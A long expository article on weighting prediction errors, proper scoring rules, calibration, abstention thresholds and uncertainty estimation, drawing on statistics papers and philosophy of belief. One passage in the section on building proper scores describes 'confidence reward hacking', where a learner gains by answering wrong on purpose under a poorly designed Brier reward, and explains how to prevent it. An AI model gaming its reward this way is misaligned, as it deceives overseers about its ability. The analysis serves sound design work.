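# Weighting prediction errors to discourage overconfident extrapolation

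## Prediction errors, weights and two kinds of caution

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is any procedure that makes predictions and adjusts itself once the outcomes are known. Examples include a running average of daily temperatures and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The prediction error is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. Error weighting means deciding how much each error should change the learner.

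The decision matters most where data are sparse. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs unlike those the learner trained on, and a good fit to the training data doesn't prevent errors on such inputs. The textbook section *Overfitting* illustrates this with polynomial curves. Higher-degree curves pass closer to the data points but swing to extremes beyond them, and every curve except the flat line eventually goes to plus or minus infinity. The data don't support these extreme predictions, which do more harm when the learner is also highly confident in them.

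### The update rule

Many learners change by a rule of this form:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error weight × prediction error

The learning rate is the fraction of a prediction error by which the learner moves its estimate. The error weight scales that movement up or down for an individual error. An ordinary average uses an error weight of 1 and a learning rate of 1/n at the nth observation, so the first observation becomes the estimate and the hundredth moves it by a hundredth of the error.

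Builders seldom set error weights by hand. They choose a loss, a number computed from the prediction and the outcome, that training reduces. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the learner to lower the loss in steps proportional to the slope of the loss, so the slope determines the weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope equals the error, so the error weight is 1 and an error twice as large moves the estimate twice as far. If the loss is the absolute error, the slope has the same size for large and small errors, so an error of 20 moves the estimate only as far as an error of 2.

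*A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (Barron, 2017) defines a family of losses in which one parameter controls how an error's effect depends on its size. At one setting, the effect grows in proportion to the error. At another, it levels off at a fixed amount as errors grow. Further along, the effect of large errors shrinks, until an error more than three times the chosen scale has almost no effect.

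The same reasoning covers learners that predict probabilities. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, the error is 1 − p. Under the logarithmic loss, −ln p, the slope with respect to the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, which equals the error, so the weight is 1. The weight is 2p(1 − p) under the squared loss, (1 − p)², and p under the plain loss, 1 − p. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) derived these ratios in *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* and concluded more generally that "a loss function does example weighting".

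### Claiming less and revising less

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.99 and the day stays dry. The logarithmic loss is 4.61 and the squared loss is 0.98. If the forecast had been 0.7, the losses would have been 1.20 and 0.49. The more confident mistake therefore has nearly four times the logarithmic loss of the milder one, but only twice the squared loss.

If rain falls on seven such days in ten, a forecaster who always says 0.99 has an average daily loss of 1.39 under the logarithmic loss, and one who always says 0.7 has an average of 0.61. Under the squared loss, the averages are 0.29 and 0.21. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true probability. With enough data, a learner trained on either loss will lower its forecast from 0.99 towards 0.7.

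Revising an estimate less after a large error is a different kind of caution. Suppose a learner's estimate of some quantity is 10, the next observation is 30, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under squared error, the estimate moves by a tenth of the error of 20, to 12. Capping the error at 5 moves the estimate by only 0.5, to 10.5, which is equivalent to giving the error a weight of a quarter. An error of 4 is below the cap, so it moves the estimate by 0.4 with or without the cap. The cap prevents most of the damage if the 30 was a typing error, but it slows learning if the quantity really has jumped to 30 and stays there. In that case, the capped learner needs twenty observations to reach 20, while the uncapped one passes it at the seventh.

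These two kinds of caution require opposite loss shapes for large errors. To discourage bold claims, a builder makes the loss climb steeply as the error grows, which also produces a large correction. To keep one surprising observation from moving the learner, the builder flattens the loss for large errors, but then a bold claim that fails incurs little more loss than a moderate one. The phrase "penalising errors" obscures this conflict because it can refer to either the height of the loss or its slope. Wang and colleagues describe height and slope as two partly incompatible ways to judge whether a loss is robust, and they prefer slope because only the slope affects the learner during training.

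The forecasts of 0.99 and 0.7 show how much height and slope can differ. The correction in the table is the slope with respect to the raw score, before scaling by the learning rate.

| Loss | Cost of a wrong 0.99 | Cost of a wrong 0.7 | Correction after a wrong 0.99 | Correction after a wrong 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, −ln p | 4.61 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Squared, (1 − p)² | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
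| Plain, 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The squared loss penalizes the confident mistake twice as heavily as the milder one, but the resulting correction is one fifteenth the size. The learner therefore abandons its worst forecasts last.

A model can also reduce the plain loss by exaggerating. On the rainy days above, always saying 0.99 gives an average loss of 0.30, while saying 0.7 gives 0.42. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, show that absolute error on probabilities, which for two outcomes is twice the plain loss, is smallest when the model reports 1 for any outcome with probability at least 0.5 and 0 for everything else. They also prove that no loss is strictly proper if wrong labels in the data leave its best solution unchanged. Wrong labels change the observed frequencies, and a strictly proper loss has its single best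 solution at those frequencies, so changing the frequencies changes the solution.

A low error weight also preserves the existing estimate, whether good or bad. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing the logarithmic loss with the plain loss in supervised fine-tuning of language models. At this stage, a model already trained on a vast amount of text learns to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

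Before fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned the training tokens an average probability of 0.81. After fine-tuning, its average accuracy on five test sets was 22.7% with the logarithmic loss and 36.5% with the plain loss. The logarithmic loss did better on puzzles about letters drawn in keyboard characters, where the starting probability was around 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of these with the logarithmic loss and none with the plain loss. The two losses gave similar results on medical questions, where the starting probability was near 0.50.

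The update rule explains the zero. When p is 0.01, the plain loss gives an error weight of 0.01, so a model that assigns low probability to everything it observes barely learns. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with image classifiers choosing among 100 categories. When all the labels were correct, accuracy was 70.0% with the logarithmic loss and 8.2% with the plain loss.

So giving surprises less weight works when the learner is already mostly right. Li and colleagues suggest checking this with the model's predicted probabilities, but they concede that the check can mislead when a model is confidently wrong, which is a problem for anyone worried about overconfidence. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of how models learn from long worked solutions, treats both losses as widely used, so practitioners still face a choice between them.

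### Calibration, noise and model uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 0.7 probability of rain. Predictions are overconfident when their stated confidence is higher than the rate at which they prove right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) measures the gap by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and taking a weighted average of the differences. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) cites a typical case from that paper, in which an image classifier had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

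Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic.

A stated probability of one half can also have two different origins. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses says one half because the outcomes vary, and more tosses won't change that. This variation is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who has never seen a particular bent coin tossed may also say one half, but because they lack data. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

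The difference between noise and model uncertainty matters for error weighting because it affects how much a learner should revise its estimate after an error. Laplace smoothing, a simple way to estimate a coin's chance of heads, uses (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). With this formula, one more head moves the estimate for the well-studied coin from 0.5 to 0.50005 and the estimate for the bent coin from 0.5 to 0.67. Noise and model uncertainty are both reasons to make cautious predictions, but noise is a reason to revise little and model uncertainty is a reason to revise a lot. A learner that combines them into a single number can't determine how much to revise.

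Whether uncertainty counts as noise or missing knowledge depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so uncertainty about the toss can be treated as missing knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that in practice, measuring additional features can reduce noise that looked irreducible.

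Researchers don't agree on the definitions either. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a belief split between two certainties, such as that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Model uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement among the candidate explanations, but close to zero if it depends on how many explanations remain, since only two are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but accepts that uncertainty which resolves with new data can reasonably count as epistemic. Whether new data would resolve the uncertainty is the useful test for choosing error weights. A single toss shows which way the coin always lands, so the learner should fully update its belief after that toss.

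### How eight examples produce a 2% forecast

*Overfitting* describes a learner trained on eight examples, each with three yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. After training, the learner assigns a chance of about 2% to a "yes" when all three inputs are "no". The data contain one example of that combination, and Laplace smoothing applied to that example alone gives a chance of one third.

The 2% comes from the training procedure. The one relevant example had the outcome "no". Under the logarithmic loss, a forecast of 2% on that example has a loss of 0.020, a forecast of 1% has a loss of 0.010, and lowering the forecast further always reduces the loss. Each pass through the data leaves a small error of the same sign, so a learner flexible enough to fit that example without spoiling its fit to the other seven keeps moving its forecast towards zero, even though repeating the example adds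 no new evidence. This is overfitting, which means relying on regularities in the training examples that don't hold outside them. As training goes on, the error on fresh data typically falls for a while and then rises.

Large networks behave the same way. According to *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022), the logarithmic loss keeps pushing predictions towards certainty even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) attributes the rising confidence to steady growth in the network's parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* finds in simulation that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident too.

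The loss allows this despite its severe penalty for confident mistakes because the penalty applies only to mistakes in the training data, and no example there contradicts the 2%. If the true chance is one third, a forecast of 2% has an average loss of 1.32 on new cases, compared with 0.64 for a forecast of one third.

Lower error weights do not reliably prevent overfitting either. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from partly false labels. With absolute error and a random start, accuracy on clean test images stayed high. When they repeated the training from networks that had already spent 500 passes fitting the false labels under the logarithmic loss, the results looked much like ordinary overfitting. The second group also reached a lower training loss, which suggests that the first had got stuck before it could memorise the false labels.

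Adding the missing evidence by assumption does help. *Overfitting* recommends pseudocounts, which are imaginary observations mixed in with the real ones. If a restaurant has a single five-star rating in a city where restaurants average three stars, adding three imaginary three-star ratings gives an estimate of 3.5 instead of 5. In the update rule, c imaginary observations lower the learning rate at the nth real one from 1/n to 1/(n + c). In this example, revising less also leads the learner to claim less, but only because the starting estimate was modest. If the learner had started from a confident estimate of five stars, the three imaginary ratings would have been five-star ratings and would have kept the estimate at five.

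### The order of decisions

The choice of penalty comes first because it determines which stated probability has the lowest expected penalty. A builder who starts from the weights and picks a loss for its tolerance of outliers may find that, as with the plain loss, the learner can reduce its expected loss by exaggerating its probabilities. The error weights come next, and they require judging how noisy each observation is and whether a large error is due to chance or carries new information.

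That judgement rests on an estimate of uncertainty, which the builder has to check against outcomes because the learner's own confidence may be of the 2% kind. For inputs unlike the training data, there are no training errors for a penalty or weight to act on, so somebody has to choose whether the learner falls back on an average, declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The builder assesses the drawbacks last, because they depend on all the earlier choices. In the example above, the cap of 5 lengthened the wait from seven observations to twenty.

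## Choosing the penalty for a confident error

The simplest penalty doesn't require the learner to state probabilities. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p). Answering beats abstaining when p is above the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.9 for λ = 9. A builder who starts from a threshold t can set λ = t/(1 − t), so a learner that should answer only when its answer is at least 95% likely to be right needs a penalty of 19.

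This idea comes from pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits C. K. Chow with the cost-based model of a classifier that may abstain. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for abstaining and derived a general relation between the error and abstention rates.

Suppose a learner faces 100 questions. It has a 0.95 chance of being right on 40 of them, 0.85 on another 30 and 0.6 on the last 30.

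| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 70 | 63.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

Raising λ from 4 to 9 removes 4.5 wrong answers and 25.5 right ones, so 9 is too high for a builder who wouldn't accept that trade.

All of this assumes that the learner's estimate of p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Suppose an overconfident learner assigns its answers a probability of 0.87 but only 72% of them are right, the same gap as in the image classifier described earlier. With λ = 4 it answers, because 0.87 is above the threshold of 0.8, and loses an average of 0.40 points per question, which is worse than not answering.

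### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Philosophers arrived at the same threshold by asking when a person should believe something. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James responded to W. K. Clifford's argument that nobody should believe anything on insufficient evidence. James held that believers have two separate goals, to know the truth and to avoid error. A person could achieve only the first by believing everything, or only the second by believing nothing. James thought the balance between the goals depended partly on temperament.

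Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, expressed James's idea numerically. A true belief scores R, a false belief scores −W, and having no belief scores 0. Believing a claim that has probability p then has an expected value of Rp − W(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds W/(R + W). Setting R = 1 and W = λ gives Chow's threshold.

Easwaran assumes that W is at least as large as R because a penalty below 1 would reward contradictions. If λ is 0.5, for example, the threshold is one third. A learner that may give several answers then gains by answering both "yes" and "no" about an event with probability one half, since the right answer earns 1 point and the wrong one loses only half a point.

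Larger penalties still allow a subtler kind of inconsistency. Easwaran's title character has written a long book and believes every claim in it, but she also believes the book contains a mistake, because every earlier book on the subject did. Her beliefs can't all be true, but Easwaran shows that such a set can be coherent, meaning that no alternative set scores at least as well in every possible situation and better in some.

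Suppose a lottery has three tickets and one winner. With λ = 1, a learner should say of each ticket that it will lose, because each assertion has a two-thirds chance of being right. Two assertions will be right and one wrong, so the learner is certain to gain 1 point, even though the three together contradict the rule that one ticket wins. With λ = 4, the same three assertions would lose 2 points, so the learner should abstain. Penalizing each answer separately doesn't make the answers consistent, so a builder who needs consistency has to require it in some other way.

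The rule also ignores how informative an answer is. Isaac Levi's *Gambling with Truth* (1967) treats accepting an answer as a gamble that risks error for the sake of information. Horowitz's *Guesswork* (2026) describes a more recent example from Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern. Asked which of four law schools an applicant will choose, a person might say "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard". The second answer is more likely to be true but less informative. If both earn 1 point when correct, a learner facing a heavy penalty for errors can keep answering by giving vaguer answers. The builder must either fix how specific an answer has to be or give more points for specific ones.

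The threshold doesn't have to be the same for every question. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst starts from the aim of being accurate and derives the view that people should believe what they are sufficiently confident of. Some versions of that aim give a threshold that varies with the claim and the context. A medical assistant could reasonably use λ = 1 for questions about opening hours and λ = 99 for questions about doses.

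### Building a proper score from threshold bets

A single threshold gives the learner no reason to distinguish an answer it is 81% sure of from one it is 99% sure of. To get a probability, the builder needs a score that depends on the stated confidence c. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A learner that is right with probability p has an expected reward of pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c). The score is proper if stating c = p maximizes this expected reward for every p, and strictly proper if no other c does as well.

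The builder can construct such a score by adding up bets of the kind Chow analysed. The learner states a confidence, and the builder enters the learner in every bet with a threshold below that confidence. For example, three bets could have thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Each gives 1 point for a right answer, and the penalties for a wrong answer are 1, 4 and 9 points respectively.

A learner that is right with probability 0.85 and reports 0.85 takes the bets at 0.5 and 0.8, so its expected score is 2 × 0.85 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.95 points. If it reports 0.95, it also takes the bet at 0.9, and its expected score falls to 3 × 0.85 − 14 × 0.15 = 0.45. If it reports 0.6, it takes only the bet at 0.5, and its expected score is 0.70.

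With three bets, every report between 0.8 and 0.9 does equally well. Placing bets at all thresholds between 0 and 1 removes this slack. Let w(t) be the weight of the bet at threshold t. The rewards are then:

right answer: f(c) = ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to c

wrong answer: g(c) = −∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to c

The bet at threshold t has an expected value of (p − t)/(1 − t) before weighting, which is positive for thresholds below p and negative for thresholds above it. Reporting p therefore accepts all the favourable bets and no unfavourable ones. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that the construction gives a proper score for any continuous, non-negative weighting, provided the reward for right answers stays finite. If the weight is positive everywhere, the score is strictly proper.

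One possible weighting is w(t) = 2(1 − t). The reward for a right answer is then 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)². For a wrong answer, the factor 1 − t cancels in the integral, leaving −∫ 2t dt = −c². These rewards are the Brier score, the squared loss written as a reward, with 1 point added for right answers.

With w(t) = 1, the reward for a right answer is c. For a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) equals 1/(1 − t) − 1, so the integral gives c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this score a Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the Brier version at low confidence and the logarithmic loss near certainty.

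| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Hybrid, right | Hybrid, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −5.91 |

The penalties are almost equal at a confidence of 0.7, but at 0.99 the hybrid's is nearly four times as large because of the bets at high thresholds. The bet at t = 0.99, for example, has a penalty of 99, which the Brier weighting multiplies by 0.02 and the hybrid counts in full. Both scores are strictly proper, so a learner that is right 99% of the time should report 0.99 under either. A builder can therefore penalize confident errors much more severely without giving the learner an incentive to misreport its confidence.

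It is natural to choose w(t) based on how people will use the forecasts. If users mostly act when a forecast passes 0.9, because a wrong action does about nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the weight should go near 0.9. Weight at thresholds nobody uses trains the learner to make distinctions that change no decision. If the users are unknown, spreading the weight widely is safer than guessing a single threshold.

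The weighting also affects the size of corrections in training. If the learner computes its confidence from a raw score with the usual logistic formula, the correction to that score after a wrong answer is w(c)c². At a confidence of 0.99, this correction is 0.98 under the hybrid and 0.02 under the squared loss. The hybrid therefore corrects the worst overconfident forecasts quickly, but it corrects severe underconfidence slowly, because the correction after a right answer at a confidence of 0.01 is only 0.01.

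A learner that chooses its answer as well as its confidence also needs an extra point for each right answer. The plain Brier score is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the confidence. An honest attempt at a question with even odds therefore scores −0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 scores almost 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The extra point prevents it by raising the honest attempt's average score to 0.25.

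Doubling the squared terms without changing the extra point brings the problem back. A learner with a one-in-four chance of being right then expects −0.125 from an honest attempt, so it does better by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier version is safe only if the multiplier on the squared terms is at most 1. A builder who wants harsher penalties should instead move weight towards high thresholds. A later section covers experiments that train language models on such scores.

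### Whether caution should change the probability

James's two goals clearly affect when a person should answer, but it is disputed whether they should also affect the probability the person holds. Thomas Kelly gives the example of two people who have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and gives the Democrat a 0.7 probability of winning. The other cares more about avoiding errors and says 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable.

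Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, argues that under strictly proper scores, different attitudes to error can't justify different probabilities. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, see the same polls and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. Under any strictly proper score, they should then end with the same probabilities, however severely the score penalizes confident errors. If one person ends at 0.7 and the other at 0.6, they must have started with different probabilities. She contrasts this with two diners choosing between French fries and ice cream, whose different tastes do justify different orders.

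Horowitz considers giving up strict propriety, which would let values change the probability, but finds serious drawbacks. The linear score, for example, is the plain loss in another form and rewards the same exaggeration. Frank Arntzenius pointed out that a person using it should take a guess and stick with it, even when she knows that more evidence will arrive in an hour. To learn sensibly over time, she would need one set of probabilities for learning and another for scoring.

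A builder can have the learner update using an estimate that isn't adjusted for caution, and apply the caution only to the decision about whether to answer. This separation is an odd way for a person to think, but it suits a machine quite well.

Richard Pettigrew argues that attitudes to risk can make different probabilities rational. In *Jamesian Epistemology Formalised* (2015), he applied James's two commands first to full belief and then to degrees of confidence. In his book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, he distinguishes two places where an attitude to risk can enter, the measure of accuracy and the decision rule, and explores the second. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) outlines the method. Before any evidence, a person has no probabilities with which to calculate an expected score, so she gives weights to the best outcome, the second best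 and so on down to the worst, and picks the starting probabilities whose weighted total is highest.

Suppose a claim is either true or false, and two people both measure accuracy with the Brier score. The cautious person, who puts a weight of 0.5 or less on the best case, starts with a probability of 0.5 for the claim. The other, who puts a weight of 0.7 on the best case, starts at either 0.7 or 0.3, since the problem is symmetrical. If both then see the same evidence, which is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the cautious person moves from 0.5 to 0.67, while someone who started at 0.7 moves to 0.82.

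Horowitz raises two objections to this approach. First, it requires people to use one decision rule to choose their starting probabilities and another afterwards, whereas in ordinary choices a person's values influence decisions in the same way throughout. Second, starting probabilities seem to be opinions about the world. If they are, allowing people to start with different ones already assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove.

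Another objection is that a person with several permissible sets of probabilities could jump between them without new evidence. According to Babic's (2025) review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Pettigrew answers that such a jump is an update, and that updates should follow Bayes' rule. Babic suggests that the person might reply that she was replacing her starting probabilities, not updating.

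Horowitz is more convincing about the score, but Pettigrew identifies somewhere caution can still have an effect, which is in the starting probabilities. That effect fades with evidence. After ten independent observations of the same strength as above, people who started at 0.5 and 0.7 would both be above 0.999. An answer threshold of 0.9 doesn't change as evidence arrives. A builder who expects the learner's first forecasts to be the dangerous ones should focus on its starting estimate, while one who is worried about the harm from each wrong answer should raise the threshold.

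Some philosophers reject scores of this kind. Selim Berker objects that such scores treat belief as a gamble, where a gain on one claim can compensate for a loss on another. Horowitz's *Guesswork* offers an alternative that doesn't assign points. Someone who must choose between two claims, and whose only aim is to pick a true one, should pick the one she finds more probable. On this account, her probabilities are accurate to the extent that they lead her to pick the true claim in choices between a true claim and a false one.

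Such guesses can reveal much of what threshold bets reveal. Suppose a person must guess either "it will rain" or "this card is red", where the card comes from a pack that is 80% red. She should guess rain only if she gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Repeating the choice with other proportions of red cards would measure her probability to any precision. But the guesses can't establish how much a wrong answer should count relative to a right one, which a builder needs to know to choose λ.

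### The mistake of weighting one side

Builders who want caution often take a standard loss and multiply the part that applies to false alarms, cases where the learner predicted an event that didn't happen. Suppose the multiplier is m. Under the logarithmic loss, a learner that reports r for an event with probability p has an expected loss of

−p ln r − m(1 − p) ln(1 − r).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best report, r = p/(p + m(1 − p)). The squared loss leads to the same formula. With p = 0.8 and m = 4, the best report is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5, even when the learner knows that the event happens four times in five.

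The hybrid score also penalizes confident errors heavily, but it avoids this distortion because its rewards and penalties change together. Honest reporting maximizes the expected score only if, as confidence rises past c, the penalty for a wrong answer grows c/(1 − c) times as fast as the reward for a right one. At a confidence of 0.8, this ratio is 4. Threshold bets always satisfy this condition. Multiplying only the penalties by 4 raises the ratio to 16, which is correct for a confidence of 0.94, so the learner reports 0.8 only when the true probability is 0.94.

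The resulting underconfidence is systematic. The multiplier divides the odds by m, so with m = 4 a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.96. Someone who knows m can undo the distortion by multiplying the odds by m, provided the learner has reached its best report. A user who doesn't know m may apply the caution twice. Suppose a false alarm harms her four times as much as a correct warning helps her. She then waits for a report of 0.8, but the learner reports 0.8 only when the true probability is 0.94.

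The damage grows if the reports feed back into learning. If the learner uses its own report as the starting estimate for the next round and applies the multiplier each time, an estimate of 0.8 falls to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.06, without any new evidence. Eric Swanson noticed the same difficulty with improper scores, which force a person to keep track of how many times she has updated.

A decision-maker might still want the distortion when a fixed system will act on the report. If an alarm has a fixed cut-off of 0.5, training with m = 4 makes it sound only when the true probability is above 0.8, because r passes 0.5 exactly when p passes m/(1 + m). This is Chow's threshold with m in place of λ. The report is then a decision signal, and the system's builder shouldn't present it as a probability. If the cut-off can be changed, it is better to train for undistorted probabilities and raise the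 cut-off, since users who weigh errors differently can then share one forecast. Focal loss and label smoothing also lower confidence, and are covered later with the methods for estimating uncertainty.

### When the learner misses the best report

The same report is best under every strictly proper score, but which mistakes are worse depends on the score. Horowitz discusses an example from Sarah Moss in which an evil scientist is about to change a person's probability from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and lets her choose which. Under the Brier version, either change raises her expected loss by 0.010. Under the hybrid, moving to 0.6 raises it by 0.014 and moving to 0.8 raises it by 0.022, so she should choose 0.6.

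Horowitz regards the case as a narrow exception, because neither option is fully rational. But a learner in training usually has limited options. A small model can't represent the true probability for every input, and training may stop before the model gets as close as it could. The score then determines which way the model errs.

The difference becomes large near certainty. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the learner can report either 0.99 or 0.61, each 0.19 away. The Brier version gives both reports a penalty of 0.036. The hybrid gives 0.99 a penalty of 0.409 and 0.61 a penalty of 0.056, so it penalizes the overconfident report about seven times as much. Tan and colleagues say a score has an underconfidence bias if it always penalizes reporting too high more than reporting too low by the same amount.

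They also construct two adjustable families of scores. In the first family, the weights are proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + k(1 − t)), and the score moves from the Brier version towards the hybrid as k grows. In the second, the weights are proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + kt), and increasing k shifts the weight towards low thresholds, where overconfidence is penalized less. For most builders who want a cautious learner, the first family works better than a multiplier on false alarms. It makes the learner lean towards caution when it can't be exactly right, and honest reports still score best when it can.

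The shape of the loss also affects which model to choose. Bear and Cushman (2020) studied this for predictions of quantities in *Loss Functions Modulate the Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-off*. A model's bias is its average error over the different training sets it might have received, and its variance measures how much its predictions vary across those sets. Simple models tend to have more bias and less variance, while complex models find real patterns more often but also overfit.

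They introduce the idea with two darts players. Lefty always hits a spot a few inches left of the centre, while Loosey scatters her darts widely around the centre. On a board with large scoring zones, Lefty wins by 400 points to 250. When only the area close to the centre scores, Loosey wins by 50 to 0.

Bear and Cushman assumed that prediction errors follow a normal distribution with mean β, the bias, and standard deviation σ, the scatter. They numerically calculated the expected loss for many combinations of β and σ under several loss functions, including the absolute error raised to the powers ½, 1, 2 and 3. They then fixed the sum of β and σ and looked for the split between them with the lowest expected loss.

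For the squared error, the best split between bias and scatter was equal. For the cubed error, which is more convex (it rises more steeply as errors grow), the best split had more bias and less scatter. For powers below 2, it had less bias and more scatter. With the power ½, adding scatter to a badly biased model could lower its expected loss, because some predictions would then land close to the truth by chance.

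Two invented models show how the choice of penalty can change the ranking. One has a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Both have an expected squared error of 5. The less biased model has the lower expected absolute error, 1.79 compared with 2.02. The more biased model has a much lower expected fourth-power error, 43 compared with 73, because it makes fewer very large errors.

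This is an argument for a simpler model if large errors are the main concern, and it applies most strongly when data are scarce. Bear and Cushman note that a builder can compare models directly where cross-validation (testing models on data held back from training) is possible. The comparison should use a loss that reflects the harm errors actually do, because a model chosen for its low squared error may not make the fewest disastrous errors.

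Bear and Cushman's evidence is mathematical, and they trained no learners and tested no people. They assumed normally distributed errors and no noise in the outcomes, and they left open how far a loss should change particular modelling choices, such as the depth of a decision tree. Simplicity doesn't guarantee modest extrapolation, because only the flat line among the polynomial curves described earlier stays within bounds.

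## Weighting each error by the noise expected in it

After choosing the penalty, a builder decides how far each observation should move the learner. When observations differ in quality, the standard statistical method is to weight each one by the inverse of its noise variance, the average squared distance of the noise from its mean. If one thermometer's readings scatter three times as widely as another's, they have nine times the variance and get a ninth of the weight.

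### The Kalman gain

Suppose a learner's estimate of some quantity has variance P, which measures its model uncertainty, and a new observation has noise variance R. The learner will move its estimate by a fraction k of the prediction error. If the mistakes in the estimate and the observation are independent, the new estimate has variance

(1 − k)²P + k²R.

The slope with respect to k is −2(1 − k)P + 2kR. Setting it to zero gives the fraction that makes the variance smallest:

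k = P/(P + R).

Engineers call this fraction the Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In the update rule, it replaces the product of the learning rate and the error weight. Dividing the top and bottom by PR gives (1/R)/(1/P + 1/R), so the old estimate and the new observation each count in proportion to the inverse of their variance.

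Let P be 4 and the prediction error 10. If R is 1, the gain is 0.8 and the estimate moves by 8. If R is 12, the gain is 0.25 and the estimate moves by 2.5. Raising P instead makes the estimate move further, as with the bent coin described earlier.

The learner needs separate values for P and R because their total doesn't determine the gain. Before an observation, the expected variance of the prediction error is P + R. Suppose this total is 16, giving a standard deviation of 4. An error of 10 is then 2.5 standard deviations, which is equally surprising however the total is split between P and R. But the estimate should move by 2.5 if P is 4 and R is 12, and by 7.5 if P is 12 and R is 4.

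Each observation also reduces the learner's variance, to (1 − k)P. If P starts at 4 and R is 12, the variance falls to 3, then 2.4, and the gains are 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. These are the learning rates of an average that starts with three imaginary observations. The pseudocounts described earlier are a special case of the Kalman gain, and the right number of them is R/P, where P is the initial variance.

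If the quantity itself drifts, the learner adds the variance of the drift to P before each observation. The gain then levels off instead of shrinking towards zero, so the learner can keep following the changes.

### Learning the noise variance

The Kalman filter needs someone to supply R. The maker of a thermometer can measure its noise, but nobody has a list of noise variances for a million photographs. In 1994, David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed training a neural network to predict the variance along with the mean. For each input, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes

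½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

where y is the outcome. This is the negative logarithm of the normal distribution's density, without a constant. Researchers call it the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It is the logarithmic loss applied to a quantity instead of a yes-or-no event, and its expected value is lowest when μ and σ² equal the true mean and variance.

The weights follow from its two slopes. Let e be the prediction error, y − μ. Only the second term contains μ, so the slope with respect to μ is −e/σ². Both terms contain σ². The logarithm contributes 1/(2σ²) and the other term contributes −e²/(2σ⁴), which add up to

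(σ² − e²)/(2σ⁴).

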